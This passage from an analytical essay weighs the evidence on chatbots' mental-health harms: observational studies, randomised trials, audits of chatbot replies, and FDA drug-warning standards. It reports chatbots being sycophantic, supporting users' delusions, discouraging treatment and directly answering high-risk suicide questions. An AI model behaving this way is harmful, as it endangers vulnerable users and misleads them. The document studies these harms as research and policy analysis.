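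The evidence of harm here therefore comes from a single survey question. The broader measure doesn't rule out harm, because it was more stable, which makes small changes harder to detect. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots held up on both measures.

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) reports on a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults. Asking ChatGPT for advice was associated with more loneliness and, through loneliness, lower well-being at a single point in time, but this link didn't appear over time. The researchers suggest that the effect may be short-lived. There may also have been no effect, with lonely people asking for more advice. Using ChatGPT for programming did predict a decline in well-being. Few people want to regulate chatbots for helping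 with code, and a study that tests many kinds of use is likely to find some associations by chance or because of the users' jobs.

The evidence on children is older still. In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied 3,843 adolescents and found that distress predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. They collected their data in China in spring and autumn 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and their examples of AI include voice assistants such as Siri. They conclude that "excessive panic" about dependence is unnecessary. That may be right about voice assistants, but the study is poor evidence about chatbots that act as a teenager's romantic partner. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes the longitudinal evidence on adolescents as especially limited, which is a problem for legislators, who often want to protect children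 first.

Studies without a comparison group can also make chatbots look more helpful than they are. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a chatbot built for mental health. Within 10 weeks their depression symptoms had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for a treatment. But people tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. Some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, a company that develops such chatbots.

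### Replika users before and after

A *quasi-experiment* tries to imitate a randomised trial using people who chose their own exposure. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Reddit posts in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. They selected people who wrote phrases such as "my Replika" (Replika is a companion app) and treated each person's first post in a Replika forum as the start of use. They then compared each person's posts from the year before that date with those from the year after.

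The researchers drew a comparison group from forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, forums about voice assistants, and two general forums on films and cute animals. They estimated each person's probability of being a Replika user from their posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress. Comparing people with similar probabilities, called *propensity scores*, removes much of the difference in those characteristics. Matching left 1,984 Replika users. The researchers also used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among users. If suicidal language rose from 2% to 3% of posts among users and from 2% to 2.4% in the comparison group, the estimate would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 percentage points.

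Software then classified the posts. Compared with the three other groups, the Replika users showed 28% to 52% more suicidal language and 63% to 106% more lonely language. The difference-in-differences estimates were in the same direction and statistically significant.

These results are worrying, but they may mostly reflect why people start using Replika. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the team also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to one during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. Someone whose partner has just died might download Replika that week and write about being lonely for the rest of the year. Matching users on the previous year's posts would barely account for the death, and difference-in-differences removes only the differences between groups that stay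 constant. The researchers checked that the groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, but that can't rule out a new event in someone's life. Replika users' scores for grief-related language also rose, which fits this explanation.

The Replika users' lonely language barely changed (a mean difference of 0.03), while lonely language in the comparison groups fell by 0.30 to 0.47, so most of the apparent effect on loneliness comes from the drop in the comparison groups. Replika may have kept people lonely who would otherwise have recovered, or the groups may have been heading in different directions anyway. The researchers say their findings don't settle whether AI companions help or harm. They also consider it impractical and unethical to assign people to use one, although researchers can ask people to stop, as in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026).

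### How many people would a study need?

None of the follow-up surveys could have detected an effect on suicide. At the US rate of roughly 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a group of 439 people would have one suicide about every 16 years.

Suppose that researchers want to detect a relative risk of 1.5, so that 14 in 100,000 non-users and 21 in 100,000 users die by suicide in a year. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called 80% *power*, and they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of people they need in each group is approximately:

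n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the yearly risk for non-users (0.00014) and p₁ the risk for users (0.00021). The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Because both risks are tiny, p(1 − p) is almost the same as p, which gives:

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.00035 / 0.00007² = 560,000

The researchers would have to follow 560,000 users and 560,000 non-users for a year, and they would expect about 118 deaths among the users and 78 among the others. The number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

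| Relative risk | People needed in each group | Expected deaths, users and non-users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 11,760,000 | 1,811 and 1,646 |
| 1.5 | 560,000 | 118 and 78 |
| 2 | 168,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 3 | 56,000 | 24 and 8 |

A 10% increase in suicides among a billion users would mean thousands of extra deaths a year, but a study would need more than 23 million participants to detect it. A legislature that waited for a statistically significant rise in suicides would probably never act on an effect of that size.

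Studies could use fewer people by enrolling only those at higher risk. If psychiatric patients died by suicide at ten times the general rate, about 56,000 in each group would be enough to detect a relative risk of 1.5, though the result would apply only to such patients. Researchers could also count a more common outcome, such as emergency visits for self-harm. Following fewer people for ten years would be less useful because companies keep replacing their models, and a regulator couldn't learn much about the current model from an average over all of them.

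A large study can also be wrong. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on suicide, that loneliness triples the risk, and that 60% of heavy users are lonely, against 20% of non-users. If people who aren't lonely have a rate of 1, the two groups have these rates:

Heavy users: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2

Non-users: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4

The relative risk would be 2.2 / 1.4, or about 1.57. With a million participants, researchers who didn't account for loneliness would very probably find a significant effect that doesn't exist.

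### What linked records could add

A proper cohort study needs data that companies and health services hold separately. A company can see when somebody used its chatbot, how long they used it and which model replied. Hospitals and death registers record who became ill or died. If a trusted body matched the two and removed the names, researchers could compare heavy users, light users and non-users without relying on doctors to ask about chatbots. Even 560,000 people would be a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

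Linked records would also let researchers study the effects of product updates. People choose how much they talk to a chatbot, but they usually don't choose when the company updates it. If emergency visits for psychosis rose among users in the weeks after an update and stayed level among non-users, loneliness would be a poor explanation, because the users were presumably just as lonely before it. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), an analysis of 185 reports of harm, recommends following people forward in time and relating their outcomes to model releases and updates.

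Researchers can also compare each person's weeks of heavy use with their weeks of light use, which removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as family history. This doesn't rule out reverse causation, because mania might begin on Monday, increase someone's chatbot use on Tuesday and put them in hospital on Friday. The messages might help identify such cases if they showed signs of illness before the heavy use began.

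Sarma's group is trying something like this on a small scale. According to UCSF Magazine, they are inviting psychiatric patients to send in their chat logs, which the researchers will compare with what they know about the patients' mental health. People who volunteer their logs probably differ from people who don't. Linking everybody's records would avoid that problem, but it could expose some of the most private things people write. Researchers could study many questions without the conversations. For example, dates, hours of use and model versions would be enough to study the effect of an update. Researchers would still miss people who use somebody else's account, and they would need data from several companies to follow anyone who switches between chatbots.

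## What have randomised trials found, and what can they not test?

Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the studies of Replika and Character.AI users, because a bereavement or a lost job can't affect which group somebody joins. Several teams have run trials in which people talked to a chatbot for weeks or gave one up. General chatbots and companions had little or no effect on average mental health, although some versions made users more attached to the chatbot. The trials were far too small and short to show whether chatbots cause suicide or psychosis. Experiments can still test other things that matter to legislators, such as whether a safeguard works.

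### Time spent with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the 981-participant trial that Diel and colleagues mention, which came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or a free choice). Participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less, but because every group used a chatbot, the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

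By the end of the trial, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk, so random assignment does not rule out other explanations for this result.

The randomised comparisons were more mixed than the null result in Diel and colleagues' summary. Among people who spent the same time with ChatGPT, both voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who chose their own topics. These comparisons aren't purely randomised, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, against 4.4 with text). If a voice harms people by keeping them talking, a comparison that holds time constant will miss that harm.

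Stopping people from using AI is a more direct test. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, researchers blocked 625 ChatGPT users from using AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group saw other people more often. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Participants' emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

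Giving up ChatGPT did not help the heaviest users most, which is evidence against hours of chatting being the cause of loneliness. However, people reported their own hours and may have misjudged them. Participants also knew which group they were in, which can influence answers about loneliness. Still, the trial is fairly good evidence that ordinary use makes people a little lonelier. It is weaker evidence about companion apps, since 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity.

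### Chatbots that act like friends

Researchers can assign a chatbot's manner more easily than the time people spend with it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues gave 2,028 UK adults versions of Llama 3.1 that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They adjusted the model's internal activity instead of giving it written instructions, so that participants couldn't easily talk it out of its assigned manner. People chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the subject (personal matters or British politics) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

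The warmer versions left people in a slightly better mood after a conversation, though this advantage shrank over the month. They had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. For emotional health, the estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) from −0.05 to 0.05. These results compare warm chatbots with cold ones, so they can't show whether both helped or harmed people. People who discussed personal matters for a month had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. The personal-matters group did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, but the researchers had not assigned people to that separate group at random.

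Warmth did increase attachment. Participants with a warmer chatbot were about 6 points sadder, out of 100, when the week's conversations ended, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Attachment was highest with the moderately warm version, which was also the closest to a typical model released in 2025. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference, so the trial gives little support to a law restricting chatbots' memory to reduce attachment.

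Kirk and colleagues also estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more shows signs of forming a dependency. They counted anyone whose sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew over the month while their liking for the chatbot fell, so the estimate is not an addiction rate. Of all participants, 23% fitted this pattern. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everybody was about to lose access. Still, a growing pull towards something people enjoy less is a good reason to run a longer trial.

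*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. However, only 155 people finished, which gave the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers express concern that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships, though those people tended to describe the impact as positive.

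The clearest sign of harm from a design choice comes from a trial of sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups did not differ in time spent with other people or in emotional well-being. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers preregistered satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, so another team should repeat the trial before anybody bases a heavy obligation on it.

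### Chatbots built to help

Chatbots designed for mental health have done better, mainly against depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools trials of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change habits. Across ten studies with 1,301 participants, depression symptoms improved by 0.40 standard deviations more than in the control groups. Eight studies of anxiety showed no significant benefit. An analysis of 18 trials, which *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises, found benefits of 0.26 standard deviations for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. Most of those trials lasted four to eight weeks. In five of them the control group was on a waiting list, which can make a treatment look more effective than it is because people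 on the list know they are not yet being treated.

Healthier users may benefit too. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot coach, among US college students. Students who received the app had better well-being than those who didn't, according to De Freitas's *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long experiment by De Freitas and others, people were less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot than before, but the relief did not build up from day to day. De Freitas also describes a trial in which texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

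Withdrawing a therapy product would take these benefits away, so they raise the threshold of evidence needed to do it. They shouldn't raise the threshold as much for a general assistant or a companion app, whose makers would need to show that their own products have benefits.

### Why a null average can hide severe harm

Suppose that a chatbot makes one user in a thousand worse by three standard deviations and has no effect on anyone else. The average then changes by:

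3 / 1,000 = 0.003 standard deviations

Kirk and colleagues could not rule out average effects of up to 0.05, so a trial like theirs would very probably fail to detect the harm from a chatbot that made one in a thousand users severely ill. If a billion people used that chatbot, a million of them would become severely ill.

Counting severe events is better than averaging, but it needs a great many people. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and dependence, not psychosis. Suppose that they had looked for psychotic episodes among their 981 participants and found none. If each person's risk is p, the chance of seeing no episodes among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none is given by:

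(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, this gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For this trial:

3 / 981 ≈ 0.3%

The result would therefore be compatible with a risk of up to about 0.3%, or about 3 million people per billion users. That is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. With 10,000 participants and no episodes, the limit would still be 300,000 people per billion.

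Suicide is even rarer. A four-week trial of this size would have about a 1% chance of recording a suicide, or about 3% if ChatGPT tripled the rate.

### Who and what the trials leave out

The rule of three also applies only to people who resemble the participants and use the chatbot as they did. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial. The girl in London recalled talking to her chatbot for twice that long at night. Three or four weeks may also be too short to detect a dependence that takes months to develop. The researchers mostly recruited adults from the general public, so few participants would have resembled the patients in the case reports.

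Ethical limits explain much of what randomised trials cannot test. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) deliberately avoided the intensive use and crises that have caused the most concern. They had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal problem or, in the control group, about hobbies. About three-quarters of those who received personal advice said they had followed it, but two to three weeks later their well-being was no different from the control group's.

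The researchers also used a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one such reply. The researchers were right to protect people, but regulators can't learn from this trial what happens when a potentially harmful reply gets through.

Researchers can enrol people who are ill when they expect the chatbot to help. *The Digital Mirror* mentions a trial in which Heinz and colleagues treated 210 patients for a month. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes another in which researchers recorded both benefits and adverse events among 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Trials of this size could detect common side effects but not rare ones. A regulator can sometimes demand a much larger trial, as the FDA did to test the psychiatric safety of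 the stop-smoking drug varenicline.

Even a very large trial may end after the product has changed. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Evidence about a feature, such as flattery or warmth, should stay useful longer than evidence about a single model, because a new model can have the same feature.

### Testing the chatbot instead of the user

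Researchers can test chatbots for dangerous replies without exposing patients to them by having software play the patient. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, SIM-VAIL. One language model plays a vulnerable user, the chatbot under test responds, and another model scores the replies. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on nine chatbots, for 810 conversations.

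Concerning behaviour was worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and it increased as conversations went on. A test that grades one reply to one message would miss that increase. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 for concerning behaviour and GPT-5 averaged 3.02, while Grok 4 scored worst. Claude models played the users and did the scoring, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored best when GPT-5 did both. Newer models have since replaced these, but the gap shows that companies could already have built safer chatbots. When the researchers replaced a single concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's next replies were safer too.

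The scores don't measure how often real users meet such behaviour, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures. Clinicians also disagreed about what counted as concerning. Their ratings correlated with each other at only 0.41, slightly less than with the automated scores (0.49). If a law penalised "concerning" replies without defining them, the people applying it would disagree in the same way.

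Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models through an application programming interface (API), which developers use to build a model into their own apps, so consumers may see different responses. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two for the research organisation RAND in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. They asked five chatbots 30 questions about suicide, each 100 times through the consumer website and 100 times through the API. The chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% of the time through the API.

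The overall share of direct answers, 69.8%, includes useful advice to people asking for help, so it is not a failure rate. The gap on the most dangerous questions is more informative, because it suggests that a model could pass a safety test on its maker's website but give riskier answers inside another company's game or companion app. A testing duty should therefore cover the finished app as well as the model. Cantor and colleagues gave the API models no safety instructions, so an app whose developer adds some would probably fall between the two figures.

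### Measuring steps towards harm

Researchers can also look for changes that might come before an illness. If flattery produces delusions through a feedback loop, users should grow more certain of their views as the chatbot keeps agreeing. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how certain they were after each conversation. The sycophantic group was not significantly more certain than the neutral group, and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. This is some evidence against the loop in ordinary users, but weaker evidence about people prone to psychosis. The chatbot also kept no memory of earlier conversations, which might have made a loop harder to sustain.

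These early changes are useful to a regulator only if they predict serious harm. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment rose while health stayed the same, so attachment may not predict illness well, at least within a month. A cohort study could check this by measuring attachment first and psychiatric admissions a year later. Attachment can also hurt people directly, as it did Soulmate users when their companions disappeared.

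### Trials of safeguards

A trial of a safeguard avoids much of the ethical problem. Everyone keeps the protections they already have, and a randomly chosen half also gets the new one. If the company already plans to give the safeguard to everybody, it can start with a random half. Such a trial directly tests whether a proposed rule would reduce harm.

Some safeguards that sound sensible may do little. Luettgau and colleagues randomly gave some chatbots a safety-oriented prompt, and it made no detectable difference to how often the chatbots gave harmful advice. Such advice was rare, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. If a rule only required companies to offer a less flattering option, many users would probably still choose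 the flattering one.

A trial's design still limits what it can show. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a browser extension that warns people about potentially concerning chatbot replies. The researchers recorded a week of normal use, then a week with the warnings on. If users became more cautious in the second week, the warnings might be responsible, but so might a news story about a chatbot death. Giving half the users the warnings in the first week would have separated these two explanations.

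Companies could run much larger trials quickly. Suppose that 1% of users who discuss suicidal plans contact a crisis line after seeing the current banner, and that a redesigned banner raises this to 1.2%. By the same formula as for the cohort studies, a company would need about 43,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If 1.2 million ChatGPT users discuss such plans each week, OpenAI could enrol enough people in about half a day. Testing whether the new banner prevented deaths would require far more people and a link to death records.

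A new safeguard can also backfire, so researchers should monitor participants and stop the trial early if they get worse. Reminders that a chatbot is not human are an obvious candidate for a trial. Where no law requires them, a company could show them to a random half of its users. Where the law does require them, it could keep the legal minimum for everyone and vary the wording, or add extra reminders at different moments.

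## How much evidence do drug regulators need before they act?

US law requires strong evidence that a drug works before a company may sell it, but much weaker evidence of harm before the company must warn people about it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies both standards, has often acted on the kind of evidence that now exists about chatbots. It later withdrew some of its warnings, so its record gives some idea of the consequences of acting early when the suspicion is wrong.

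### Benefit before sale, harm afterwards

The FDA approves a drug only if adequate and well-controlled studies provide "substantial evidence" that it works. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes these as studies that can separate the drug's effect from a placebo effect, biased observation or a change in the disease that would have happened anyway. The FDA generally used to want two such studies. A 1997 law let it accept one plus confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) announces a draft policy that focuses on this option. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials had concerns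 about how the agency developed and announced the change.

The number of trials matters because a useless drug will pass a single trial about 2.5% of the time at the usual significance level. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With one trial each, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones would pass, so about a fifth of the drugs that passed would be useless. With two trials each, 81 working drugs would pass, along with an average of less than one useless one. The confirmatory evidence is meant to substitute for the second trial.

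The standard of evidence for harm is much lower. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a company must warn doctors of an important hazard once there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug, even if nobody has definitely established that the drug causes it.

Trials before approval are too small to find rare harms, which is one good reason for the lower standard. The FDA approved varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after trials with 4,690 people (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019, *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration*). By the rule of three, a reaction that none of those people had could still affect up to about 0.064% of users (3 / 4,690). About 8.9 million people in the US had received a prescription by July 2011 (FDA, 2011, *Safety review update of Chantix (varenicline) and risk of neuropsychiatric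 adverse events*), and 0.064% of them is about 5,700 people.

A warning also leaves the drug on sale, so a mistaken warning often does less damage than a mistaken approval. But the warning on varenicline may have done considerable damage.

### What each kind of warning requires

A drug label can mention a harm in several places, and the evidence needed differs between them. The standards below combine the regulation with the FDA's advice to companies in *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011).

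| Part of the label | Evidence of causation | What else the FDA looks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adverse reaction | "Some basis to believe" that the drug caused the event | An undesirable effect |
| Warning | Reasonable evidence of a causal association | A reaction that is serious or affects how doctors should use the drug |
| Boxed warning | Ordinarily clinical data, though serious harm to animals can be enough | Usually a reaction that is very serious compared with the drug's benefit, or a serious one that careful use can prevent |
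| Contraindication (a situation in which doctors should not use the drug) | A known hazard; if patients have already had the reaction, a well-established causal relationship | A risk that clearly outweighs any possible benefit |

The boxed warning is the FDA's most prominent warning, but it mainly requires a worse outcome than an ordinary warning does, not better evidence of causation. The FDA can therefore put a boxed warning on a label because of a suspected link to suicide, when the same quality of evidence about headaches would never justify one. Of the four, only the contraindication clearly requires more certainty, and it is also the only one that means doctors should not use the drug at all in some patients.

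A drug's label should warn of a serious reaction even before anyone has had it, if the drug's chemistry or its effects on animals make the reaction likely. The label should generally acknowledge that no case has occurred. However, the FDA excludes purely theoretical possibilities from contraindications.

To decide whether there is reasonable evidence of causation, the FDA considers seven factors, some of which overlap with the criteria that Bradford Hill proposed in 1965:

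1. how often people report the event;
2. whether it is more common with the drug than with a placebo or another treatment in controlled trials;
3. whether higher doses make it more common;
4. whether it fits what scientists know about how the drug acts on the body;
5. whether it follows the drug at a plausible time;
6. whether it stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient restarts;
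7. whether related drugs cause it.

There is no formula for combining these factors, and Herndon (2019), *Adverse Reaction Information in the Prescribing Information*, a training talk by an FDA doctor, describes the decision to list an event as an adverse reaction as a matter of judgment. Herndon recommends that companies normally leave an event off the list if it was no more common with the drug than with a placebo, unless other evidence, such as its timing, strongly suggests that the drug caused it.

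The evidence on AI-associated psychosis is stronger for some items on this list than for others. There are many reports, but news coverage affects their number. No trial has been large enough to compare rates of psychosis. Heavier users in the OpenAI and MIT trial were lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how much to use the chatbot. The proposed feedback loop is plausible but unconfirmed. The timing fits in several published cases, but the evidence from stopping and restarting chatbot use is poor.

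I think a drug with this record would very likely carry a warning for people who already have a psychotic illness, given the transcripts in which chatbots supported delusions and discouraged treatment.

The same record would not support a contraindication, because nobody has established the causal relationship. For people with no history of psychosis, it is debatable whether the record would support even an ordinary warning.

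### Medicines withdrawn on case reports

Regulators have gone much further than warnings on weak evidence. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of suspected harm, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. For each one they recorded the best evidence available before the first withdrawal:

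| Best evidence available | Medicines | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systematic reviews | 6 | 1.3% |
| Randomised studies | 27 | 5.8% |
| Non-randomised studies, such as cohort studies | 43 | 9.3% |
| Case reports | 330 | 71.4% |
| Reasoning about mechanisms | 56 | 12.1% |

The 71% may be slightly too high, because the scale used puts case-control studies in the same category as case series, although case-control studies have a comparison group. Reliance on case reports has also declined. They were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn medicines launched in the 1950s, but for only 35% (9 of 26) of those launched between 2000 and 2008. The recent figure is based on few medicines and leaves out any from those years that regulators withdrew after the search ended.

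These figures describe the evidence regulators had, not how often the regulators were right. Countries often disagreed. Only 43 of the 462 medicines left the market worldwide, while 179 left it in just one country. Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

Case reports also tend to go unchecked. The review *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) cites a study of 63 suspected drug reactions that medical journals reported in 1997. Researchers never evaluated 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies supported the suspicion in only three.

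Some withdrawals do seem to have saved lives. In New Zealand, for example, asthma deaths fell markedly after the inhaled drug fenoterol left the market. Acting late can also do harm. Among 81 drugs launched after 1950 and later withdrawn over deaths, 38 stayed on sale for more than two years after the first reported death.

Many of these withdrawals involved harms that are easier to trace to a cause from individual cases than suicide or psychosis. Liver damage was the most common, and was the reason for withdrawing 81 of the 462 medicines. When a healthy person's liver fails soon after they start a new drug, there are relatively few other explanations to rule out. The way a sedative overdose stops breathing is also well understood. The 330 medicines therefore don't establish that case reports are good enough evidence for regulating chatbots. Varenicline is a much closer comparison, because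 the suspected harms were psychiatric and its users were already at higher risk of them.

### The warning on varenicline

The anti-smoking drug varenicline went on sale in 2006 under the name Chantix. The following year a neighbour killed a musician who had been banging on his door and ranting, and the musician's girlfriend blamed the drug. The publicity prompted many similar reports, according to UNIAD's *Suicide Warnings for 2 Anti-Smoking Drugs*. By November 2007 there were reports of 116 people with suicidal thoughts and 37 with suicidal behaviour, including 19 deaths, according to PsychiatryOnline. By July 2009 the FDA had received reports of 98 suicides and 188 attempts.

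Those numbers sound alarming, but they need a base rate. Suppose that all 8.9 million people who had received varenicline by 2011 took it for 12 weeks. At the US suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, the number who would die by suicide during treatment even if the drug were harmless is:

8,900,000 × 14 / 100,000 × 12 / 52 ≈ 290

Fewer people had taken the drug by 2009, but smokers are more likely than other people to have mental health problems, and doctors don't report every death. The 98 reports therefore don't show whether the drug was harmless or dangerous.

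The FDA had reasons to worry besides the number of reports. Nicotine withdrawal can affect mood, but some reports concerned people who hadn't yet stopped smoking. The trials before approval had typically excluded people with psychiatric disorders, so they provided little evidence of safety for the patients most at risk. The agency issued its first safety communication in November 2007 and a public health advisory in February 2008. In July 2009 the FDA (2009) required a boxed warning about hostility, agitation, depression and suicidal thoughts or actions, and ordered the manufacturers of varenicline and bupropion, another stop-smoking drug, to run a large trial.

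#### Seven years with a box

Two cohort studies came first. Both compared psychiatric hospitalizations within 30 days among people who took varenicline and an equal number who used nicotine replacement. Among veterans, 16 of 14,131 people who took varenicline were hospitalized, against 21 who used nicotine replacement. In the military health system, the numbers were 18 and 16 out of 11,978 in each group. The second result was compatible with anything from a 43% lower risk with varenicline to a risk more than twice as high. In 2011 the FDA decided that both studies were too small to assess rare events, and it kept the boxed warning.

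Davies and Thomas (2016), in *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline*, argued that the FDA should remove varenicline's boxed warning. They had worked on a study of 119,546 British patients that found no evidence of more self-harm with the drug. They thought patients and doctors would take the warning to mean that the drug caused psychiatric harm, which the case reports behind it couldn't show. But the evidence from randomised trials was still thin in 2015. When they pooled the trials available that year, the odds ratio for suicide or attempted suicide was 1.67, with a confidence interval from 0.33 to 8.57, which is too wide to be much evidence of safety.

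The trial that the FDA had ordered finally reported in 2016, and Davies and Thomas considered it the best evidence so far that varenicline did not cause psychiatric harm. The researchers randomly assigned 8,058 smokers in 16 countries to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks, then followed them for another 12. About half had a psychiatric diagnosis. The FDA (2016) gives these rates of clinically significant psychiatric events:

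| Group | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No psychiatric diagnosis | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

Varenicline looked no worse than a placebo among people without a diagnosis, but among those with one it had 2.7 more events per 100 patients than the placebo. A rough calculation, assuming about 1,020 people in each group, gives a confidence interval from about 0 to 5.4, so the trial does not rule out a modest increase among the people the FDA had worried about most. Most of the events were temporary and did not lead to a hospital stay.

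In the same trial, 18% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis who took varenicline stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24, compared with 8% on placebo. That is about one extra person who quit for every ten treated. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016 because it judged that this benefit outweighed the risk, but it kept an ordinary warning on the label.

Even this trial was far too small to measure suicide. At the general US rate, the expected number of suicides among 8,058 people followed for 24 weeks is about 0.5. The FDA settled for a broader and more common set of psychiatric events, and a chatbot regulator would probably have to do the same.

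#### What the warnings may have cost

Desai and colleagues found that the number of patients receiving varenicline each quarter through the US Veterans Health Administration fell by 69%, from 32,581 in early 2008 to 10,182 a year later. It fell by only another 19% in the year after the boxed warning. In Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, prescriptions fell by 38% in the year after the 2008 advisory.

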